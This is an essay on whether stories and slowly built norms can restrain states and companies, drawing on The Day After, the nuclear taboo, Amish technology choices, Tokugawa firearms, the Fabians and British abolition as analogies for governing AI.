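Few stories have become common knowledge as quickly as *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on November 20, 1983, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012). Its makers called it apolitical and turned down help from the Department of Defense, which had insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. Both sides of the nuclear weapons debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze held viewing parties, while supporters of deterrence feared that frightened viewers would turn against American policy.

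Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random telephone surveys across the country on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it aired. Views on armaments and nuclear war hardly changed, so neither side was right about the film's effect on opinion. The researchers also found no sign of a new movement in the number of people who contacted the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups. Unexpectedly, support for President Reagan rose, although the film's admirers had hoped to undermine his policies. A poll about *Amerika*, a 1987 series about a Soviet takeover of the United States, also found little change. Before the series, 45% of those asked thought military spending was too high, and afterwards 42% of its viewers did (EPPC, 1987).

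The film had little room to change these opinions. Some polls in 1982 found that eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze. People had also learned from weeks of publicity what they were about to see, so even those who answered before the broadcast had heard much of the argument. A survey taken the same night also can't detect slow change, such as the influence historians look for in Victorian novels and poems about factory labour.

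Other reactions did change. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, were less hopeful about surviving one and were less keen to survive it. They felt less able to help prevent one, but more of them intended to try, especially those who had watched the film. Many of the changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the public controversy, which would fit the idea that a broadcast works partly by making everyone aware that others are thinking about the subject. But they had no comparison group that the controversy hadn't reached. The Soviet Union had also shot down a Korean airliner that autumn, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Europe, so some of the fear may have come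 from the news.

The two studies are compatible, because people can worry more about nuclear war without changing their minds about how to prevent it. The film made the question more urgent, but both sides already had an answer. Overpeck similarly concludes that the film had little impact on opinion about a freeze but drew many Americans into the debate.

### Did the film move the president?

A film that did not change public opinion could still have influenced policy by changing the mind of one powerful viewer. Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for October 10, 1983, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". David Craig, in Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023), argues that the film helped to shift American strategy in the Cold War. The order of events fits his argument. Reagan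 gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles.

Reagan's own account suggests otherwise. Later in the same diary entry, he wrote that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. Gizmodo reads the diary as evidence that he thought the film confirmed his tough policy. In his *Diary Entry* for November 18, 1983, two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote that the film showed why his government had to carry on as it was. The new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

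Reagan's more peaceful aims also predated the film. He had said publicly in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. By the time he saw the film, he had opened talks on reducing long-range missiles and offered to remove medium-range ones from Europe. Other events that autumn could have frightened him just as much. In early November the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of an attack, and on November 18 his defence secretary and top general briefed him on the plans for nuclear war. The 1987 treaty is also hard to imagine without Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The film may have deepened a fear Reagan already had, but neither his diary nor the White House papers point to a decision he would have made differently without it.

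Those papers show more clearly how a government responds to a powerful story. Kevin Hopkins, who ran the White House's policy information office, saw the film on November 2 and wrote to Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers, the next day. Hopkins (1983), a memo filed under the title *The Day After*, called the film "well-done and powerful" and expected it to have a significant effect on public opinion. Hopkins wanted the government to limit the damage or turn the film to its advantage. He advised Reagan's supporters not to attack ABC, quibble about the plot or dispute how terrible a nuclear war would be. Instead, he wanted them to agree that such a war was unwinnable and argue that this was why America needed strong defences and real arms reductions rather than a freeze. He attached an article and a five-minute speech for the president to give just before the film.

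Hopkins did concede that officials should stop making claims like one from earlier in Reagan's presidency, when a defence official said Americans could survive a nuclear war if there were "enough shovels to go around". But he proposed changing only what the government said about its policy. He also took the film seriously before it aired on television, and he expected it to have more effect than surveys later found. A story can therefore influence officials merely because they expect it to move voters, though they may respond only by changing what they say.

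Even if the film had changed Reagan's mind, that would only show that a story can persuade one powerful person. The cultural argument also depends on a norm that would last after he left office and apply to his opponents in Moscow.

### Stories about AI

Another film from 1983, *WarGames*, has a better claim to have influenced Reagan, and it is about AI. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer that almost starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan watched it in June, asked his top general whether such a thing could really happen, and heard a week later that the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later he signed a directive on the security of government computers. Experts had worried about this problem for years, but the film brought it to the attention of someone who could act. Acting was also easy because the United States gave up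 nothing by protecting its own computers, whereas a government that slowed down its AI companies would give up something it values.

Stories about AI may also direct attention to the wrong problem. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on such stories with researchers from Cambridge. They found that popular stories tend towards extremes of hope and fear and usually give AI a human-like body. They warned that this could misinform public debate and affect research, funding and regulation. Someone who expects a robot with red eyes may not recognise the danger in a program that screens job applications or writes computer code. But the report covers only what stories contain and why they might matter, not how much any story changed what its audience thought.

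Experiments come closer to measuring this. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which still worried them more. This answers a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, at least as far as opinion goes. But a headline has no characters to identify with, and the participants read alone, just as the people with CDs in Mexico listened alone. The experiments measured worry, which *The Day After* also raised, and did not test whether a shared story changes what people expect of one another.

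### From households to companies and states

No evidence from Brazil, Rwanda or Mexico shows that a story can make an organisation accept a financial loss. A sceptic could therefore accept all of these results, which concern families, villagers and television viewers, and still doubt that they matter for AI. A Brazilian couple who wanted fewer children could have fewer, and they lost nothing if their neighbours had more. A company that gave up a profitable AI product would lose money, and it would lose more if its rivals kept selling theirs.

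The studies are more relevant to the people inside the organisation. An engineer who doubts that a model is safe to release may keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues are confident. The listeners in Rwanda became more willing to contradict the first proposal in a meeting, as she would need to do. But they were deciding who should look after a stereo, whereas speaking up could put her career at risk. A story could also change what customers or voters tolerate, which would matter if their disapproval hurt the company more than restraint would.

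Anyone who tells a story for such a purpose should also expect unintended effects. *The Day After* won sympathy for Reagan. Brazil's military rulers wanted to fill the country's empty regions, but the television network they promoted helped to shrink families. A frightening film about AI could likewise persuade viewers that their own country must build the most powerful systems before its enemies do, and an official in Hopkins's position could make that case while accepting everything the film shows.

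Frightening stories can also leave people feeling helpless. Besides the gloom that Schofield and Pavelchak found, the villagers invited to the meeting in Mexico became more pessimistic about whether men would become less violent, possibly because the drama had told them about a problem without offering a way to act on it. Kumar recommends that such campaigns give people clear institutions to turn to. A film about AI might end by naming a regulator or a company to put pressure on. The film might then achieve more, but it would also be part of a protest campaign.

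## Whether norms can bind powerful actors

The second premise requires norms to hold even when a state or company could lose a war or a market by refusing a useful technology. Technological determinists doubt that norms can do this.

### Competition as a filter

Scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to criticize others' views rather than to describe their own. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that the view deserved more serious consideration and described a mechanism that could make it true, which he called military-economic adaptationism.

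Suppose five neighbouring kingdoms learn of iron weapons, which the priests of all five condemn. One king ignores his priests, arms his soldiers with iron and conquers a neighbour. The other three kings can copy him or risk being conquered too. A century later every surviving kingdom uses iron, although almost everyone disapproved of it at the start. The same can happen less violently in markets, when a firm that rejects a cheaper method loses its customers to a firm that adopts it.

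On this view people are free to choose, but societies that make certain choices do not last. This process takes time, so it explains change over centuries better than change over years. Dafoe accordingly thought that scholars who see choices everywhere and determinists who see none could both be right, at different scales. Some evidence supports determinism at the largest scale. *Rise of the War Machines*, a study of pre-industrial societies over almost 10,000 years, found that world population, contact between regions and enabling advances such as ironworking strongly predicted changes in military technology. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government played no major role. We would expect roughly this result if rulers' preferences mattered little in the long run, though a sophisticated government isn't necessarily inclined to refuse a weapon.

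Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, calls determinism a "red herring" because people can always resist the forces around them. He borrows the medievalist Lynn White's image of a new technology as an open door that people can choose whether to enter. White thought that the stirrup let an armoured horseman put his full weight behind a lance, and that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel chose to build an army of such horsemen, seizing church land to pay for it. Other societies had the stirrup but didn't build such armies. Historians have attacked White's account, but Roland keeps the image and adds that people choose twice, when they invent something and again when they adopt it. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States developed long-range bombers while continental European powers concentrated on fighters.

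These choices were real, but every one of those powers built military aircraft. Another of Roland's examples is the war chariot, which dominated the Near East for centuries and then vanished within about a hundred years. Roland himself says that while it dominated, states either adopted it or dropped out of the competition. It probably disappeared because something beat it on the battlefield, and nobody suggests that people came to disapprove of it. Roland concludes in *Is military technology deterministic?* (2020) that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic. Dafoe could agree, because his argument requires only that the king who refuses iron will probably lose his kingdom, and Roland's examples don't show otherwise.

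Roland also describes how people can lose control of a choice they once had. Those who want a new technology may hire others to develop it, as armed forces hire weapons companies, and the two groups then keep each other in business. Eventually they may reach an outcome that neither would have chosen. Jedlička sees the same pattern in AI, among technology companies, their investors and the government agencies that want the technology for defence. A norm against some use of AI would therefore have to overcome domestic interests as well as fear of foreign rivals.

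Dafoe's mechanism should be weak where a society is sheltered from competition, where the technology offers little advantage, or where all rivals hold back together. The two cases people most often cite to show that a society can refuse a technology both involve shelter from competition.

### How the Amish judge a device

The Amish are Christian communities, nearly all in North America, with about 400,000 people including children. They are known for their horse-drawn buggies, but they also use machines such as gas refrigerators and workshop tools driven by compressed air. Before they accept a device permanently, they want to know how it will affect the community.

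Among the Amish, a trial of a new device usually starts with one user, who may first ask the bishop of the local church district, which typically has 20 to 40 families. According to the writer Kevin Kelly, who has spent time among the Amish, a bishop may agree on condition that the user gives the device up if the others later decide against it. The neighbours then watch the user more closely than the device, noticing whether he still eats with his family, visits the sick and asks for help at harvest. Ministers discuss the matter, often with colleagues from other districts. Twice a year, before communion, the members review the district's mostly unwritten rules, and communion goes ahead only if they broadly agree. The church warns a member who defies a rule and may eventually shun one who persists.

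Members often settle on a limit. Around 1910 the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, turned against telephones in the home, which they thought encouraged gossip and replaced visits. Later they let several families share a telephone in an outdoor booth. A farmer could still call a vet, but the cold booth discouraged chatting. Most Amish may likewise ride in a car but not own one, so they can get to a hospital without scattering across the county every weekend.

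Several conditions make this possible for the Amish. Their districts are so small that everyone can see who has put up a wire. Members join by adult baptism, promise to keep the rules, and broadly agree on what the rules are for. They can leave, but those who do can lose their family and friends. The Amish are pacifists, but they live in a country with a very large army, so ploughing with horses does not leave them open to conquest. American law also exempts them from some of the obligations of other citizens, such as keeping their children in school after about age fourteen.

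Economic competition does affect the Amish. As farmland became expensive, many Amish men took up carpentry and other trades, and some districts relaxed their rules on tools and telephones so they could earn a living. Still, the Amish population has roughly doubled every twenty years, because families are large and most children stay. A society can evidently refuse useful technology without shrinking if other people defend it and buy its goods.

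An AI company could copy parts of the Amish procedure, such as a trial that the user has agreed in advance to end. But the Amish decide only what their own members may use, and they never influenced whether Detroit companies built cars. Their method also depends on being able to withdraw the device after the trial.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

The other favourite case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1867). Portuguese traders had brought guns in the 1540s, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. In a 1979 book, Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, claimed that the Japanese then gave up guns and returned to the sword for more than two hundred years. In the usual telling, the warrior class thought guns dishonourable and feared what peasants could do with them. Perrin took the episode as proof that people can control technology,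 according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979). The abandonment ended after American warships arrived in 1853 and Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with medieval weapons.

Historians of Japan have rejected most of this. Peter Lorge, whom the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, writes that Perrin was "simply wrong". Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects evidence from Japanese archives. Villagers in major parts of the Kumamoto domain owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number had risen to 586 by 1836. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. The "sword hunt" of 1588, which supposedly disarmed the peasants, mostly regulated who could carry swords in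 public as a mark of rank.

Perrin did have some evidence of decline. According to the blog, one series of production figures in his book fell to 35 guns in some years and 250 in others for most of the eighteenth century, whereas a single army had fielded 10,000 gunners in 1575. But a country at peace needs few new military guns, whatever its people think of them.

Instead of the legend, Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them as signals. Lords held back partly because shooting their own people would have cost them their legitimacy. The villages also decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one village took a gun away from a man it judged selfish. The understanding mostly held, though it broke down in the uprising of 1637–1638. So the Japanese kept guns but restrained one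 use of them, with the help of a government that threatened harsh punishment for private violence. Enomoto suggests that Perrin's version appealed to readers in the 1970s who dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. Her version is a closer parallel to what happened with those weapons.

### The nuclear taboo

A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) argues that there is now a taboo against the first use of nuclear weapons. By this she means a belief that using them is wrong, not just the fact that no state has used one in war since 1945. If she is right, this is the best evidence for the second premise, because the states that held back were armed rivals with no one to protect them.

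Few people expected a norm against using nuclear weapons to develop. About 86% of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki shortly after the war. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the country's top military officer, predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. History supported his prediction, since armies had generally come to treat new weapons as normal. The hopeful exception was poison gas, which armies had used widely in the First World War but hardly at all on the battlefields of the Second. In June 1945 a group of atomic scientists suggested that the bomb might follow the same pattern.

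Tannenwald traces the taboo to several causes, including a mass movement. The movement began in earnest in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout across the Pacific, and grew through petitions, marches, radio appeals and voyages into the testing zones. Scientists, including those of the Pugwash conferences, publicised what radiation does to the body. People began to think of the bomb less as a large explosive and more as a poison. By the mid-1950s most Americans opposed using it first, well before most of their leaders considered such a policy.

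Cold War power politics also contributed. The Soviet Union had the larger conventional army but was behind in nuclear weapons, so a norm against using them would have hurt the United States more. The Soviets regularly proposed a ban, and a communist-led organisation launched the Stockholm petition of 1950, which Tannenwald reports 500 million people signed. American officials dismissed this as propaganda, with some reason, since the Soviet Union was building bombs as fast as it could. But many people already felt the same way about nuclear weapons.

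States without nuclear weapons used the United Nations to oppose them. The first resolution of its General Assembly, in January 1946, called for the elimination of atomic weapons, and in 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a category separate from conventional arms. From 1961 the newly independent countries had the votes to pass resolutions condemning nuclear use as a crime against humanity. The nuclear powers could ignore these resolutions but repeatedly had to explain why.

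Individual leaders also shaped the nuclear taboo. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to further atomic attacks, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He later kept the bombs in civilian custody. Tannenwald thinks that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

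Only a little of this resembles slow cultural change. The fear of radiation spread partly on its own, and each crisis that passed without a nuclear attack made such an attack seem more abnormal. But the anti-nuclear movement had organisations, demands and named opponents, and governments conducted the diplomacy. The taboo is therefore better evidence that norms can bind powerful actors than that culture alone can produce such norms.

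### What American officials said in private

Tannenwald's best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from officials who wanted it gone. In October 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". That month the government adopted a policy that nuclear weapons would be as available for use as other munitions. For the next five years Dulles argued in speeches and articles that small nuclear weapons were much like ordinary ones. He also had to contend with allies such as the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who Dulles said thought using them was wrong for religious reasons.

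The campaign failed. In May 1957 Dulles told the council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that if America used them, others would see it as a ruthless military power like Germany before it. When advisers praised the latest hydrogen bombs in August 1958, Eisenhower replied that world opinion was more powerful than the bombs in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. That year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests.

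These remarks are credible because the speakers made them in private and disliked what they were describing. They show leaders following a norm they did not share. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger were in the same position during the Vietnam War. Nixon talked about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but according to Tannenwald both men knew that other people's beliefs constrained them. By contrast, Dean Rusk, secretary of state in the 1960s, seems to have shared the taboo. He later wrote that America would have worn the mark of Cain for generations if it had used the bomb.

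It is harder to say how often the taboo decided the outcome. Tannenwald claims only that it appears to have helped prevent a casual resort to nuclear weapons in the Asian crises of the 1950s. Presidents had other reasons to hold back. In 1967, for example, a group of physicists advising the military concluded that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would bring no decisive advantage and would be disastrous if the other side acquired them and used them in return.

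### Fear, prudence or taboo?

Deterrence is the obvious alternative explanation, since a government that expects nuclear retaliation doesn't need a norm to stop it from attacking. It probably explains most of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union after the early 1960s, when each could destroy the other. It explains less about the 1950s, when the American lead was enormous, and even less about wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and a defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union a defeat in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons. Deterrence is still relevant in the first two cases, because North Korea and North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies. But fear of retaliation doesn't explain why Dulles worried about looking like Nazi Germany.

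Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, preferred to call the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition rather than a taboo. He thought states kept it up out of prudence, partly because they feared setting a precedent that others would follow. Tannenwald replies that the leaders themselves spoke of a taboo and felt a moral obligation. She adds that a taboo, unlike a tradition, can survive a violation if everyone else reacts with horror. Her first point is convincing for some leaders, such as Rusk. Her second is a guess, since nobody has broken the taboo, and she concedes that it is more fragile than the taboo against incest. Prudence and morality may also be hard to separate in practice, because a president may hold back out of prudence, fearing condemnation from people who think using the weapons is immoral.

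Survey evidence poses a more serious objection to the idea of a nuclear taboo. If using nuclear weapons were taboo, people should reject it even when it would be useful. Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in an experiment described in Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) and published as *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. When both strikes were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and mostly judges them by their military usefulness.

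In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) described a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Sagan told a Harvard audience that 60% of respondents approved of the bomb when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60% when it would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). In another version, where the alternative was a peace that left Ayatollah Khamenei in place as a spiritual leader, more than 40% preferred to kill 100,000 people. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* attributes this result to a hunger for vengeance. In Stanford News (2017), Sagan called the public's support for sparing civilians "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

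Americans are not unusual in this. Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, found that 37 to 54% of respondents supported nuclear strikes, even when another country carried them out. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no nuclear retaliation to fear.

The surveys also cast doubt on one piece of Tannenwald's evidence, the decline in approval of the 1945 bombings. Approval had fallen to 45% by 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. People may have changed their minds about Hiroshima without changing what they would accept in a war of their own.

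Tannenwald's article predates these surveys, but two of its points bear on them. She locates the taboo in law and in the expectations of governments and international bodies, so it could survive even if many citizens didn't share it. The surveys measured private attitudes, which are not yet norms. Many respondents who approved of a strike in a questionnaire might think differently after seeing photographs of the dead. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 article in *International Organization*, similarly calls the survey research impressive but theoretically flawed as a guide to why states hold back.

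But public disapproval helped restrain Eisenhower. If most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike during a bloody war, a president would have only foreign opinion and his own conscience to restrain him, and some presidents might ignore both.

She also argues that prohibitions rarely make an act impossible. They narrow the acceptable exceptions, which for nuclear weapons has left something like a last resort. That exception would cover public support for nuclear use to save the country from destruction, but not the public's willingness to accept two million deaths to avoid losing 20,000 soldiers.

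According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, later researchers mostly accept that the nuclear taboo exists and ask how strong it is and when it weakens. That seems right. The taboo has probably been real among officials, who have at times given something up to uphold it. But Press and his colleagues found that aversion to using nuclear weapons falls as their military advantage rises, much as the formula for tipping points would suggest. No nuclear power has yet faced a war in which it expected the bomb to save it from conquest.

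### Using the bomb and building it

While the taboo was forming, the United States increased its stockpile from about 1,000 nuclear warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The world total peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Critics have asked how using nuclear weapons can be taboo when governments spend fortunes preparing to do it. Tannenwald answers that governments came to believe in deterrence, which requires having the weapons and not using them. She even thinks the taboo made deterrence more stable. A norm against using nuclear weapons can therefore make an arsenal more tolerable, and so easier to keep.

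Attempts to restrain the development of nuclear weapons had weaker results. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere and ended most of the fallout that had frightened people, but the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, and did so underground. In 1978 protests led President Carter to shelve the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon that kills mainly by radiation. Many people feared it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable. President Reagan ordered its production three years later.

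The nuclear freeze movement was the most direct attempt to stop governments from building nuclear weapons. It grew out of a 1980 proposal by the American researcher Randall Forsberg, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying them. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, and voters approved the freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it that year. Millions also demonstrated in Western Europe against new American missiles. America's Catholic bishops published a severe moral criticism of deterrence.

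Tannenwald credits these protests with helping to bring Reagan's government back to arms control talks. The timing fits, since talks on medium-range missiles opened in November 1981 and talks on long-range ones the following June. The protests also renewed the argument over whether NATO should promise not to use nuclear weapons first, though the taboo on use was by then some twenty years old. But there was no freeze, because the House of Representatives passed only a non-binding resolution for one in 1983 and the Senate rejected the idea. The new missiles went to Europe on schedule. One of the largest protest movements in American history, making a demand that most Americans supported, may have hastened negotiations but failed to stop production.

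Building nuclear weapons is harder to restrain than using them, for reasons that also apply to AI. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded in a war, and a leader tempted to use one can usually choose another weapon. Building happens out of sight, each side suspects the other of doing it, and whoever stops first may fall behind for years. This is the competition Dafoe described.

If the main danger of AI lies in particular uses, such as letting a machine decide whom to kill, the nuclear taboo is a fairly encouraging precedent. But people would need to agree on a line as clear as the one between nuclear and conventional weapons. Even that line did not exist until people drew it, and Tannenwald warns that smaller, more usable bombs could blur it. AI has few lines that clear, because the same model may write school essays and help select targets.

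If building the system is itself dangerous, the nuclear precedent is much less encouraging. A stored warhead does little harm unless someone fires it, but an AI system that its makers could not control, or that thieves could steal, might do damage before anyone decided to use it. A taboo on use would come too late, so the norm would have to restrain laboratories during development. The nuclear freeze movement failed to impose that kind of restraint on weapons building.

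The spread of nuclear weapons to new countries is a partial exception. Only nine states have them, although many more could have built them, so most governments have accepted a norm against building them. But that norm came with a treaty, inspections, export controls and promises of protection from allies, and the countries that already had the bomb kept it. It also helped that enriching uranium is slow, expensive and hard to hide. Tannenwald thinks the weapons' slow spread gave the taboo on using them time to become established. Training a leading AI model is expensive too, but the result is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it within hours.

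## Clubs that set out to change ideas

The third premise is that slow cultural change achieves more than clubs, protest or revolt, or as much with fewer downsides. Clubs are the closest alternative to slow cultural change, because they also work by changing minds and usually expect to wait years for results. But a club has members, money and a plan, so its contribution is easier to check.

### Theories of patience

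The Fabian Society, which British socialists founded in 1884, took its name from a Roman general who wore down Hannibal's army by avoiding battle. But the playwright George Bernard Shaw recalled in an 1892 lecture, *The Fabian Society*, that its members first hoped for a "tremendous smash-up of existing society". In 1886 a meeting they had called voted by 47 to 19 for ordinary politics instead. Sidney Webb defended this approach in *The Historic Basis of Socialism* (1889), arguing that important changes had to be acceptable to a majority, gradual, not immoral in most people's eyes and, in Britain at least, peaceful. By "gradual" he meant that a change should cause no dislocation, though it might still be rapid.

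The Fabians called their method permeation. It resembled what AI safety advocates call the inside game. They joined the local associations of the Liberal and Conservative parties, proposed resolutions there and placed friendly articles in a London newspaper. Around 1887 they had fewer than a hundred members and about £40 a year. Shaw nevertheless credits them with most of the ideas of the majority on London's first county council, and with pulling the Liberal programme to the left. Then a Liberal member of parliament, whom Webb had coaxed into agreeing with the socialists' aims, realised what he had agreed to. The party's leaders united against the Fabians, and by 1892 Shaw considered permeation "played out" in party politics and wanted a new party. According to *Fabianism, permeation and Independent Labour* (Bevir, 2009), Webb preferred to keep giving expert advice to those in power.

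Shaw was boasting about his own society, and his comparison of Liberal programmes shows that they changed but not why. Still, his account of where permeation stopped is credible because he was admitting failure. Persuasion worked on people who had little to lose, but failed once the leaders saw what the Fabians wanted to take from their supporters.

Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist leader whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926, wanted to know why revolution had succeeded in Russia and failed further west. In notes collected in *A Gramsci Reader*, he answers that in Russia the state was everything, so revolutionaries could win by storming it, which he calls a war of manoeuvre. In western countries the state was only an outer ditch. Civil society, including schools, churches and trade unions, stood behind it and kept people loyal to the existing order even when the state was in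 trouble, so revolutionaries first had to fight a long "war of position" for these institutions.

Gramsci, who is often cited for the idea that politics follows culture, wanted a mass party to lead the struggle and thought moral reform had to come with a programme of economic reform. His editors stress that he never gave up on revolution. His work therefore gives little support to a strategy of cultural change without organisation.

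The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), opposed the goals of the Fabians and Gramsci but admired the socialists' patience. He argued that voters get nearly all their ideas from "secondhand dealers in ideas", such as journalists, teachers, clergy, novelists and cartoonists. These people are rarely experts, and they judge a proposal by how well it fits their general picture of the world, so whoever shapes that picture eventually shapes policy. Hayek says that even newspapers with capitalist owners had spread socialism, because owners can't easily control the judgment their employees use in their daily work.

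Hayek therefore advised his fellow liberals, by which he meant supporters of free markets, to give up immediate influence on those in power and try to win over intellectuals instead. He argued that anyone who wants influence this year must sound practical to those in power, and so will avoid the bold speculation that attracts intellectuals. He wanted liberals to write a "liberal Utopia" and leave compromises to politicians.

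His evidence was that intellectuals had favoured socialism for years in every country that later moved towards it. That order fits his theory, but it would also have occurred if factory poverty had persuaded intellectuals first and voters later. He also leaves out ideas that intellectuals loved but no government ever adopted.

### Twelve men and the slave trade

The campaign against the British slave trade is the most famous success of a club. In the 1780s Britain was the leading carrier of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. British Quakers petitioned Parliament against the trade in 1783, and a committee of six then spent three years sending pamphlets to influential people. According to *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), most recipients praised the Quakers' compassion and did nothing.

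In May 1787 a new committee of twelve met in London. Nine of its members were Quakers, according to Spartacus Educational's *Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade*, but they put forward two Anglicans, Granville Sharp and Thomas Clarkson, because Parliament would take them more seriously. William Wilberforce agreed to speak for the committee in the House of Commons. Nearly all the members wanted to end slavery itself, but they decided to attack only the trade because Parliament was reluctant to interfere with property or colonial legislatures. They expected that planters who could no longer buy slaves would treat their existing slaves better, and that slavery would then weaken.

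The committee's stated purpose was to collect evidence and distribute publications, according to Literary Hub's *How the Potter Josiah Wedgwood Created an Iconic Abolitionist Medallion*. Clarkson travelled 35,000 miles in seven years, giving lectures and questioning sailors, according to Understanding Slavery's *The Campaign for Abolition*. Wedgwood's medallion showed a kneeling man in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", and supporters wore it on bracelets and hairpins. The committee printed 7,000 posters of a diagram showing captives packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, toured the country with his best-selling autobiography. The poet William Cowper wrote verses that became a popular song.

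Public attention grew very fast. The *Gentleman's Magazine* did not mention slavery in 1787 and mentioned it 68 times in 1788. In Manchester, which sold cloth to the slave ships, one in five people signed a petition against the trade. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with 390,000 signatures, more than the number of people who could vote. The committee had become the centre of a mass movement, so what followed was not the work of a club alone.

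After the Commons rejected abolition in 1791 by 163 votes to 88, many families stopped buying West Indian sugar. Women, who could neither vote nor sit on the committee, were prominent in the boycott. Between 300,000 and 500,000 people took part, and sales fell by a third to a half, according to Anthis and Anthis. Yet British ships carried more captives in 1792 than in any previous year. A slave revolt had wrecked production in the French colony of St. Domingue, which had grown a third of the world's sugar, and prices rose, so planters elsewhere could profit by growing more. The boycott may have helped by making people feel responsible for slavery, but it failed to shrink the trade by changing tastes.

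In 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade from 1796, but the House of Lords let the bill die. Britain then went to war with revolutionary France, and reformers came under suspicion. A law of 1795 limited public meetings to fifty people, and the local committees stopped meeting. Wilberforce kept reintroducing his bill, and in 1796 it lost by four votes while several of his supporters were at the opera.

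The abolitionists' breakthrough came in 1806, when they backed a wartime law that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. They presented it as a blow to France, and it removed a large part of the trade before the planters' allies had organised against it. A sympathetic government was now in office, and in February 1807 the Commons voted for full abolition by 283 to 16.

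### Revolt and emancipation

The Act of 1807 did not free any enslaved people. A new society, founded in 1823, asked for gradual emancipation, and Parliament asked colonial legislatures to improve conditions for enslaved people, with little result. By the early 1830s campaigners outside London had lost patience, and *The Mobilisation of British Public Opinion Against the Slave Trade and Slavery* describes them as defending an uncompromising moral stance.

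Just after Christmas 1831, enslaved people in Jamaica, led by Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, refused to work without wages. The strike became an uprising of up to 60,000 people, a fifth of the island's enslaved population. They burned plantations and killed about 14 white people. Soldiers and courts killed more than 500 rebels, and white mobs destroyed the chapels of missionaries they blamed for the uprising. The missionaries went home to Britain and told huge audiences what they had seen.

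In 1832 Parliament reformed its elections, and the planters' lobby lost seats as a result. In 1833 Parliament received antislavery petitions with more than 1.3 million signatures, and that August it passed the Act that ended slavery in most of the empire. Slave owners received £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved received nothing. Most of them had to keep working unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

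### Why did Britain do it?

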